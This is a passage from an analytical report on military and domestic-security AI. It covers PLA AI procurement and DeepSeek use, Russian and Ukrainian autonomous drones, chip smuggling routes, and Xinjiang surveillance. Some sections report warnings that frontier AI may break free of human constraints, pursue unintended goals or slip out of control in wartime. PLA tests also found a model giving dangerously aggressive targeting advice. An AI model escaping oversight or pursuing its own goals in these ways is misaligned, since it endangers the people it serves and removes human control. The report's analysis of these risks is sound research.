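Much of the technology comes from outside the traditional arms industry. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms manufacturers to make civilian goods too, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence policy. It aims mainly to move technology the other way, from civilian companies and universities into the armed forces, and to expose state arms manufacturers to some competition. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou note in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) that officials now use the term less often in public, though their goals have not changed.

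A unit posts a request that describes the system it wants, the deadline and who may bid, and later publishes a notice naming the winner. Many requests for AI allow only three to six months for the work. Many also require a bidder to have been in business for at least three years, which keeps out young companies that might have the best ideas.

The PLA's public contracts are often small, but a company may still have good reasons to bid for them. A successful public contract can lead to unadvertised ones that the PLA awards by invitation. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies, and their profit margins can be higher than in the civilian market.

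### What the procurement records contain

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published two studies of these records, both covering January 2023 to December 2024. For the more recent one, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 requests related to AI. They found none for a major weapons system. PLA units wanted things like:

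- decision-support software that would collect news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest and political crises;
- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles;
- software to recognise submarines by their sound and help torpedoes home in on targets;
- tools to track satellites and interfere with their signals;
- an "intelligent deepfake system", with a searchable library of source material in at least ten languages;
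- quick translation of Ukrainian texts, presumably to learn from a war that China is not fighting.

Probasco and colleagues see the many requests about submarines and satellites as an effort to offset American strengths. This is reasonable, since the US Navy would be the PLA's main problem in a war over Taiwan. The requests about space are harder to interpret because they are short, "algorithm" may refer to ordinary orbital calculations, and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor detects. Other requests, such as those for software to watch people inside China, have little to do with the United States.

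The earlier study covers purchases. McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 award notices and 1,560 winners, then looked more closely at the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts:

| Type of supplier | Total disclosed value | Average contract | Most successful supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | China Electronics Technology Group, 90 contracts |
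| Other companies | $100.8 million | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital, 20 contracts |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, 92 contracts |

State-owned companies received about 63 per cent of this money, although the other companies won more contracts. The PLA therefore buys AI from many companies outside the state arms industry, but these companies have not displaced the old suppliers. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion is the reason. The division between the two kinds of company is also uncertain, because the study relied on what each company said about its owners. iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives were behind the new owners.

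The notices that included a price totalled $535.5 million, or roughly $256,000 per contract. The Pentagon's four AI contracts of July 2025 could together be worth $800 million. The comparison suggests that most of the visible Chinese purchases are trials, but it is a poor guide to total spending because the most expensive Chinese projects are probably secret.

The PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. This is an increase of about 20 per cent, although the study reports 16 per cent. The disclosed value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent.

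The records omit classified work and lack award data for the first four months of 2023. More importantly, they do not show whether a system worked or whether anyone used it after delivery. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity. Other researchers therefore cannot easily check their interpretation of the requests.

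### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Military-civil fusion is especially easy with open models, which anyone can download and run without a contract with the developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes some of the best known. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, reports that dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 called for tools based on DeepSeek. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters reporters saw a dozen such tenders and one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba, but could not verify everything Jamestown had found.

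*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes several of these requests. One unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another wanted it in a command system for a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training ground that would connect to DeepSeek and similar models and include "intelligent attack". Another request involved "psychological attack" and propaganda.

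Chinese military researchers favour DeepSeek partly because it runs on Huawei's chips, which reduces their dependence on American ones. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology claim that training it takes about 40 per cent less energy than training models of the GPT-4 class. A smaller model can run on a drone or a ship, so it may keep working when jamming cuts the connection to a data centre. These claims come from advocates of the technology, and the energy comparison is with a class of model that dates from 2023.

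The best-documented use of DeepSeek is in aeronautical research. In May 2025 a senior engineer who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said that his team was using it for this purpose. Jamestown reports that some pilot projects are also under way, but this does not show that front-line units rely on DeepSeek to choose targets. Much of the PLA's other AI work also looks experimental. According to the researchers cited in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, China is running quick and fairly cheap tests of what is already available, in the hope that small gains will add up, instead of waiting for a breakthrough.

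### What slows the PLA down

The Party's desire for control gives it reasons both to adopt military AI and to restrict it. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is particularly interested in decision-support systems because it does not trust its officers to make good decisions. This motive would exist even without an American programme. But the Party is reluctant to let a machine make decisions outside its supervision. In a 2025 PLA study, Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng expect unmanned warfare to become a main form of combat and insist that the Party must remain in control of it, Bill Gertz reports in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅰ)*.

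In the second part of his column, *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅱ)*, Gertz quotes the analyst Arostegui, who thinks mandatory political oversight and ethical reviews could make PLA units slower than American ones. Political officers are there to protect the Party and would not necessarily protect civilians, but any extra person who has to approve an attack gives the unit another chance to notice a mistake.

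Chinese military researchers have doubts about the technology. Jamestown cites experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defence Academy who judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms. The more compact V3 fitted better but reasoned less well and sometimes gave unstable or dangerous advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluators complained of uneven response times and tests with too few samples. Even the institutions that support DeepSeek want its models to pass military-grade checks and people to keep authority. These criticisms concern models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The criticisms also fit the argument that armed forces have their own reasons to test a weapon.

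Xi's purges may have made officers more cautious about buying. In 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the department that buys the PLA's equipment, for corruption. In October 2025 it expelled nine more senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the military. After these expulsions, officers could see signing an ambitious contract with an unfamiliar company as a risk to their careers. However, the number of AI awards grew in 2024, so the purges seem to have had a limited effect on small purchases.

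The PLA's lack of combat experience is harder to fix. Ukraine can revise a drone after seeing it fail at the front, and the United States has now used Maven in a large war, whereas the PLA must rely on exercises, simulations and other countries' wars. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of the PLA's readiness, takes its title from Chinese commentators' name for the complacency of an army that has not fought for decades. For AI, part of the problem is a lack of combat data. A model trained to recognise targets in orderly exercises may do badly against an enemy who hides them.

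The PLA also has trouble getting advanced chips, which American export controls restrict. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s so that it could use DeepSeek and Qwen to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Whether it got them is unknown.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, published Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves itself very quickly, it might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Eleven days later the journal's website published an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026), that repeats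 the warning word for word.

Qing Yuan is nearly as worried about military AI. The essay warns that automated command systems leave less time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake could easily escalate a conflict. It adds that existing law does not settle who would answer for a war crime, and it calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. But it does not mention the PLA's own programme, and it blames the lack of cooperation on "certain countries" that restrict exports and form exclusive clubs. It recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and holding long-term talks on autonomous weapons.

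The essay is good evidence that Party theorists can now discuss loss of control openly and treat it as a serious danger. In the race model, a government that believed this would set d, the chance that haste ends in disaster, fairly high, which favours restraint if its rival agrees. The essay is weaker evidence about what the PLA will do. A government can fear a future superintelligence and still buy software to detect submarines by sound, and a warning about shared dangers also supports China's diplomatic case against American chip controls.

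### Does each side overestimate the other?

A 2021 CSET study found that the PLA regarded the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for AI. American analysts draw similar lessons from China, and Probasco and colleagues cite the PLA's short deadlines as a reason for the Pentagon to reform its purchasing. People in each country who want faster adoption can therefore cite the other country in support.

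Some American claims go further than the evidence. McFaul and Bresnick have little doubt that the PLA is "moving quickly to develop and deploy military AI systems". Their documents are much stronger evidence of development than of deployment, and they acknowledge that the records do not allow comprehensive claims about adoption. A more striking example is Gertz's column, which opens by saying that the PLA is preparing drone strikes to kill enemy generals. But in the passage he quotes about killing generals and scientists, Zhao and Zhang predict that *adversaries* will use this method, though they may propose such strikes elsewhere in their study.

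A Chinese officer could easily overestimate American AI in the same way. Hegseth's promises of speed and the opening bombardment of Iran attract more attention than weaknesses such as the half-empty office for responsible AI or the chatbot that invented a nuclear cargo. Chinese strategists also worry that American AI could help to find their nuclear forces, and a planner with that fear has strong reason to assume the worst. However, there is little direct evidence that Chinese planners do overestimate American AI. Their interest in countering American submarines is not evidence of it, because the United States does have an advantage under water.

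The Chinese state newspaper Global Times makes the opposite accusation. Its September 2026 article *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* argued that people in Washington exaggerate a "China AI threat" to justify chip controls. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but it may be partly right. American analysts could also be underestimating the PLA's classified programmes, which may be larger or better than the open records suggest.

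The Cold War shows the danger of acting on such guesses. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missiles, and some American officials predicted that it would soon have hundreds that could reach the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force in turn.

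Satellites could correct the mistake because missile launchers are large and stand in the open. A mistaken belief in an AI gap could last much longer because software is hard to inspect from outside.

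## Russia, Ukraine and North Korea: AI weapons under war and sanctions

Ukrainian specialists can examine some of Russia's military software directly, because they recover Russian drones that failed to explode, sometimes with a readable computer inside. Their findings are probably the best public record of weapons moving from remote control towards autonomy. The war is also a test of how isolation affects weapons development, since Russia builds its drones under Western sanctions, North Korea has lived with much tighter restrictions for years, and Ukraine can buy parts openly from most of the world.

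### Why jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft whose pilot steers by live video from its camera. Radio carries the video to the pilot and the steering commands back to the drone. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting strong noise on the same frequencies. According to 24tv.ua's *Украинский FPV-дрон с ИИ научился проводить атаки даже после потери связи*, Russian jammers increasingly break the link in the last seconds of a flight, so a pilot who has flown well for many kilometres can still miss. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

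One remedy is a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and cannot be jammed. But the cable's weight reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry, and Army Technology reports that fibre-optic drones miss as much as 80 per cent of the time. Fibre has also become scarce. In Censor.NET's *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells software for autonomous drones, says the shortage is pushing manufacturers and units towards these drones, which are cheaper and fly further.

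That software provides terminal guidance, which means that in the last stage of an attack, a computer on the drone steers it to a target that a person has already chosen.

### One attack from launch to impact

The Fourth Law's guidance module, the TFL-1, costs $50 to $100, no more than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone. On a Ukrainian drone called the Kolibri 10 Advance, an attack goes like this:

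1. A pilot launches the drone and steers it by video. A cruise mode can hold its course, height and speed through areas of heavy interference.
2. The pilot finds a target and locks on to it from up to a kilometre away.
3. The software takes over the steering, finding the target in each new camera image and correcting the course. As long as the link holds, the pilot can still move the aiming point.
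4. Jamming cuts the link, and the pilot loses both picture and control.
5. The drone keeps tracking the target until it hits or misses.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of a test outside Kyiv of another drone with this guidance. The pilot locked on to an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, then let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosives, flew itself to the car.

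Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made largely of foam and plywood, uses a similar method. According to Bondar's CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), the drone's basic guidance follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without recognising what the object is. It therefore cannot tell an armoured vehicle from a bus, and relies on the operator to choose the right target.

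A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon, because a person picks the target. But human control also includes the ability to stop an attack, and the pilot loses that ability when the link fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target. Artillery crews have always accepted a similar limit, since they cannot call back a shell.

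### Drones that find their own targets

A few drones also search for targets themselves. Russia's V2U, which carries up to three kilograms of explosives, appears to be one of them. Bondar reports that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, while those from October and November had no means of communication, and so no link to jam. They navigate without GPS by using a laser altimeter and following the terrain. An image-recognition program running on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer small enough to fit in a drone, looks for vehicles, infrastructure and people.

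Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. The lack of modems in some V2U drones is good evidence for this, but accounts of how V2Us behave are weaker evidence. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. An operator may have been involved, since V2Us from June and July still had modems. Bondar also says that nobody has confirmed the theory that V2Us stay in formation by recognising marks on each other's wings. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes coordination across dozens of V2Us, while Bondar describes groups of six or seven.

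In the most serious known case, a more advanced Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the half-dozen in the group was transmitting. An unencrypted Jetson Orin held pictures of the terrain and code for recognising particular kinds of target. The experts think an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and its software chose what to hit there, probably propane tanks. If so, it was an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose the area.

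Almost all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. The reporters saw two unexploded drones with Nvidia computers inside, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone with no antenna might be following a fixed route, so the code is the more important evidence. It also quotes Bondar as saying that, if the findings are right, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone using such a system. Bondar's April study had already mentioned civilian casualties from Russia's use of the V2U, but gave no number.

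A person also decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. The drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building, so it may have missed any target its software had selected, but a pilot with the same orders could have killed the same people. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that Russia uses autonomous weapons than that autonomy caused the deaths.

Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and DSnews' *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026) reported their mass use there three days before the deaths. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, though no deaths from them had been reported by late August. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes Ukraine's Bumblebee drones,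 which come from a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and can pick out a target, lock on and attack with or without a pilot.

### Production and hit rates

Ukraine's forces expected to receive three million FPV drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as the year before, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025). In the first half of 2026, drone contracts were worth about $7.5 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and the number of targets hit each month rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June, according to Defence Ministry figures in Hodunova's *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (2026). Ukraine also made about 300 long-range drones a day in August and plans to make 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia*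 (2026).

It is unclear from these totals how many of the drones have terminal guidance. About 20 brigades were using the TFL-1 in November 2025, and NPR reported nearly a year later that dozens of units used one of the drones built around it. For Russia, Bondar says every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic AI functions as standard. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with 400 Lancets. The Lancet, an older attack drone, costs around $50,000, while the Molniya initially cost about $300.

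The evidence on accuracy is much thinner. Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), which summarises reporting by Le Monde, gives results from two Ukrainian units:

| Drones | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| TFL-1, first unit | 10 hits in 10 launches | The unit, in its first tests |
| TFL-1, 412th Nemesis brigade | About half of 20 launches successful | A pilot in the brigade |
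| Drones with TFL-1 in general | Two to four times as effective | The manufacturers |
| Fibre-optic drones | Up to 80 per cent miss | Not stated by Army Technology |

The two units got very different results from the same module, and both samples are small. The Nemesis pilot's result from 20 launches is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. 24tv.ua notes that the manufacturers have not explained how they tested their claim. If half of guided drones hit, the claim implies that only one in eight to one in four of the others do. That is plausible under heavy jamming, but nobody in these accounts flew both kinds under the same conditions. The rise in Ukraine's monthly hits does not confirm the claim either, because Ukraine was also buying far more drones.

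Claims about the accuracy of Russian weapons can be just as doubtful. The Lancet's manufacturer says the weapon has hit fast Ukrainian naval drones, and reports describe software that steers its final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied video of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's work.

### How quickly the two sides adapt, and what they test

According to Army Technology, new countermeasures can make even an excellent drone useless within a few weeks. A six-month testing programme might therefore approve a drone for conditions that no longer exist. Ukraine's combat units choose many of their own drones through a state marketplace, and models in stock reach them in nine days on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence credits the marketplace with making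 manufacturers compete to improve their products (*95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made*).

Russia reached a similar speed in a different way. Volunteers built the first Molniya drones in garages, the model appeared at the front in May 2024, and the state then paid for mass production. The Defence Ministry also copied a volunteer training network when it set up Rubicon, an elite drone unit that teaches other units what it has learned.

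It is harder to show how much Russia and Ukraine copy each other. Both have adopted terminal guidance, but both face heavy jamming and can buy similar cheap computers, so they might have adopted it independently. Ukrainian developers do worry about copying, since they say the TFL-1 will not work on a Russian drone even if Russia captures it. There is better evidence that each side responds to the other's defences. In September 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported President Zelenskyy's claim that Russian documents showed plans to spend about $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

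It is easier to see where Russia and Ukraine test their weapons than which tests they have shortened. Ukraine formally approves a drone before the state buys it, and Censor.NET reports that the UB60D, another drone with the TFL-1, passed tests under difficult jamming. Russia often tests its weapons in combat. The state funds designs that have already worked at the front, and it kept changing the V2U while using it, despite the civilian casualties. Some Russian contract soldiers go to the front after a total of three weeks of training.

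Combat quickly shows whether a drone can survive jamming, but it is a poor test of whether the drone can recognise civilians. A V2U without a modem sends back no pictures, so unless another drone films the attack, its makers may never learn what it hit. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could make an error and threaten civilians or friendly troops. Deep in enemy territory, as at Minab, the people at risk are mostly the other side's civilians.

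Azhnyuk, an arms manufacturer, told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses, "we've lost", because machines decide in microseconds and people can take minutes or days. His argument describes a security dilemma. But jammers, which are mainly defensive, were enough to make each side want terminal guidance, even if its rival had no autonomous weapons. His argument fits the next step better, when software chooses the target, although an FPV pilot can already choose one in seconds.

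### How sanctioned states get chips and parts

Bondar studied a database in which Ukrainian military intelligence lists foreign parts from captured Russian weapons. Of more than 5,350 components in January 2026, 705 came from drones and could support AI:

| Type of part | Number | Share from US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |

Overall, American companies made about 56 per cent of these parts and Chinese companies less than 9 per cent. Bondar counts only parts relevant to AI and classifies them by where the manufacturer has its headquarters, so an American chip that a dealer in Hong Kong ships to Russia counts as American. This may explain why the Chinese share is so much lower than in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), where the estimate is that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical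 electronics in Russian drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) gives a Ukrainian estimate that about 60 per cent of foreign parts arrive through China, and Bondar agrees that China is the main route.

Parts like the Jetson Orin are hard to keep out of Russia. Nvidia sells the Orin to students, programmers and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. The company does not sell it in Russia, but buyers there can get it from intermediaries. The Insider reports that one Nvidia module in a Russian missile dated from March 2025, three years after the full-scale invasion, so Russia is not just using up old stock.

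Russia also gets restricted electronics through India. India has not joined the Western sanctions, and its companies can legally export these goods to Russia. According to reports from 2024, India was the second-largest supplier after China, and its shipments included servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, some of them sent through drug companies. The United States has imposed sanctions on some of the Indian firms involved.

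### What Russia, Iran, China and North Korea exchange

Kempkey and colleagues describe a "learning community" in which these four states share battlefield lessons and help one another evade sanctions. The best-documented exchanges are these:

| From | To | What it provided | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Russia | Shahed attack drones and the expertise to build them at Alabuga, a Russian industrial zone | Bondar |
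| Russia | Iran | Russian-built Shaheds, which Iran reportedly used against the United Arab Emirates in 2026 | Bondar |
| China | Russia | Electronics, cloud computing and research partnerships | Bondar |
| North Korea | Russia | An agreement to send up to 12,000 workers to build drones at Alabuga | Kempkey and colleagues |

Russia and its partners mostly exchange hardware, labour and manufacturing skill, and it is less clear how much military AI they share. Russia has added computer vision to some of its Shahed drones, but Iran's part in those upgrades is uncertain. Russia and Iran signed a memorandum on AI in 2025. Russian and Chinese officials said in February 2024 that they had discussed doctrine for military AI, although China is more willing than Russia to accept limits on autonomous weapons.

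North Korea is the most isolated of the four and the hardest to assess. Its state news agency reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI, and published photographs of a drone striking a target. The photographs cannot show whether software or a pilot steered the drone. Ukrainian specialists could check Russia's technology because they recovered the computers, but outsiders have no hardware from the North Korean government's tests to examine.

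The claim is plausible because basic guidance modules are cheap and object-recognition software is publicly available. North Korean troops who fought for Russia in the Kursk region also saw how drones are used in a modern war. Workers at Alabuga could learn to mass-produce attack drones, but assembling airframes would not teach them to train recognition software. North Korea's production capacity may therefore improve faster than its AI.

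### Did isolation slow Russia down?

Isolation seems to have slowed Russia's most ambitious projects. The Russian state wants to expand its AI computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030, but it acknowledges in its strategy that it has limited access to advanced computers and foreign research. Skilled workers have left the country. Kronshtadt, a company that promised large drones able to lead swarms of smaller ones, was heading for bankruptcy by August 2025, and CSIS found no sign that the company's swarms had reached the battlefield. Sanctions contributed to the company's troubles, along with bureaucracy, debt and the loss of a major investor.

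Russia has focused on cheaper uses of AI. Its developers adapt open models from abroad, including Meta's Llama and China's Qwen and DeepSeek, and its drone builders use ordinary electronics that are hard to ban. The designers of the Molniya drone chose simple materials partly because they expected shortages.

Ukraine faces no such sanctions and still builds huge numbers of cheap drones with terminal guidance, so jamming and the need for mass production probably explain these drones better than isolation does. Sanctions may have delayed individual Russian models or made their parts more expensive, but they did not stop a small computer from reaching a drone in Zaporizhzhia. They have hindered large AI systems more, because those need thousands of advanced chips and years of steady investment.

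### Smaller wars as testing grounds

Kempkey and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper that smaller wars deserve more attention from researchers concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, who usually concentrate on war between great powers. Smaller wars here include those between a great power and a weaker state, so the war in Ukraine counts. The paper sets out to test the assumption that smaller wars are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than great-power war, against the alternative that the two are within a factor of ten of each other in importance.

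They consider whether smaller wars make great-power war more likely, make catastrophic terrorism more harmful, or increase the harm from losing control of advanced AI. For the first two questions, they break the risk into factors and judge from earlier research and historical cases whether each factor will rise or fall. One of their models is:

Risk of great-power war = instability effect × rate of great-power crises × chance that a crisis becomes a war

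The instability effect is 1 if smaller wars make no difference. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a crisis every ten years and one crisis in twenty leads to war. The annual risk is then 0.5 per cent, and an instability effect of 1.2 would raise it to 0.6 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues judge only whether AI and smaller wars raise or lower these numbers, and do not estimate the numbers themselves.

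The testing-ground argument has two steps. First, armed forces develop AI weapons faster in a real war, and other countries learn from the results. Kempkey and colleagues consider this close to certain, and other evidence supports it. Pete Hegseth used Ukraine to justify his Autonomous Warfare Command, and Chinese units have asked for software to translate Ukrainian texts. Second, great powers respond by arming faster, which makes war between them more likely. The paper calls the resulting increase in risk "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

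Their confidence in the other arguments varies:

| Argument | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| Great powers backing opposite sides are drawn into a direct war | Somewhat likely to raise the risk, perhaps by little |
| Smaller wars damage trust and alliances between great powers | Somewhat likely to add instability now, likely later |
| Smaller wars increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism | Likely or probable |
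| Smaller wars increase the harm from loss of control over AI | Possible, and the most speculative |

They base their wording on the British intelligence services' probability scale, but "somewhat likely" is not a term on that scale, so it is unclear what percentage they mean.

Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the superpowers, although they attribute this to successful crisis management rather than low risk. Cheap drones may help defenders more than attackers, which would make an invasion less tempting. They also cite Scharre's case against calling the competition an arms race, and accept that much of the spending on autonomous weapons may have little to do with any particular war. Because several of their arguments involve the spread of AI, they may be counting the same danger twice.

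They reject the assumption that smaller wars matter much less for great-power war and terrorism. But they never estimate the risk of great-power war by other routes, so they cannot show that the difference is less than a factor of ten. They make a stronger case for more research than for ranking the two dangers close together.

Kempkey and colleagues' argument about loss of control is the closest to the race models. A country fighting for survival may accept a less reliable AI system if safety work would delay it, though it also wants weapons that do what its commanders expect. The V2U fits this willingness to accept unreliability, because Russia kept using it while still working out its faults. Its software can kill the wrong people, but it only recognises objects and steers towards them. It cannot pursue a plan of its own, as Kempkey and colleagues fear much more capable systems might.

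## AI for policing and border control at home

Governments also use AI on people inside their own borders, usually presenting it as protection against terrorism, crime or illegal migration. Police in China's Xinjiang region and immigration officers in the United States both use software that combines scattered records and picks out people for attention, but the consequences for those people are very different. In Xinjiang, officials have sent people to camps without trial for lawful behaviour. American officers look mainly for people they can legally deport, and anyone they detain can ask a judge to intervene, although the government has not always obeyed the judges.

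### How the Xinjiang platform works

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019, cites credible estimates that the government was holding up to a million people there in "political education" camps. Police in the region use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a central system that officers reach through a phone app. Human Rights Watch, an international campaign group, obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and enlisted the Berlin security company Cure53 to take it apart. The platform works roughly like this:

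1. Officers record personal details, down to a person's height in centimetres and the colour of their car, and link them to the national identity card number.
2. The platform follows the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles, and takes in records of electricity use and visits to petrol stations.
3. Software flags whatever it treats as abnormal, such as a phone registered to someone else, high electricity use or a trip outside the home area without police permission.
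4. An officer investigates the person and reports back through the app.
5. Officials decide whether to detain the person, restrict their movements or leave them alone.

The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Officers must also look out for people who donate to mosques, who rarely socialise with their neighbours, or whose relatives have a new phone number. Supervisors use the app to score officers on the tasks they complete, so officers have little reason to ignore a flag.

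Most of these flags look like fixed rules that an ordinary database could apply. The platform's power probably comes more from the amount of data it combines than from sophisticated prediction, although PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* describes AI-driven risk scoring in the region. Human Rights Watch had no password and did not connect to the servers, so it could study the app's pages and source code but not the central system's calculations.

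### Leaked records and later changes

Leaked documents show that the authorities detained many of the people the platform flagged. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables in November 2019. According to one bulletin in the set, the platform flagged more than 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed 706 in criminal detention. At that pace, few of them can have had a careful investigation. In December 2020 Human Rights Watch described another leaked file, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The authorities had cited terrorism or extremism in only about a tenth of the cases.

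Xinjiang's government announced in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", but many Uyghurs have since received long prison sentences. A national privacy law that came into force in November 2021 covers state bodies, but they need not tell people about the data they collect if doing so would impede their work. Much less is known about how the platform operates today, because the app that Human Rights Watch studied dates from November 2017 and independent investigators cannot work freely in the region.

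### "AI-tocracy": protest and facial recognition

Xinjiang is an extreme case, so a poor guide to why the rest of China buys surveillance technology. In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) examined the reasons using records from across the country. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 purchases by public security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

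They compared unrest in each prefecture, the level of government below the province, with police purchases three months later:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + local conditions

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country. β is then the extra buying that follows extra unrest. But a city's rapid growth might lead to both more protests and more software purchases. The economists therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the weather, since a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but gives the police no separate reason to buy facial recognition.

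The main results are below. A standard deviation (SD) is a measure of how much a figure typically varies.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Police purchases of facial recognition, after 1 SD more unrest | 0.20 SD higher; 0.35 to 0.38 SD using weather |
| Police purchases of surveillance cameras, after 1 SD more unrest | 0.42 to 0.44 SD higher; 0.56 to 0.60 SD using weather |
| Effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest, with 1 SD more police AI | About a quarter smaller |
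| The same, with 1 SD more police AI and cameras combined | More than half smaller |
| Supplier's software output two years after its first such contract | About 10 more products, 5 of them commercial |
| Supplier's chance of starting to export | 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points higher |

About 18 more incidents in a quarter led to roughly 0.7 more police contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. Police departments that bought the software later hired fewer officers, and more of their new recruits worked at desks.

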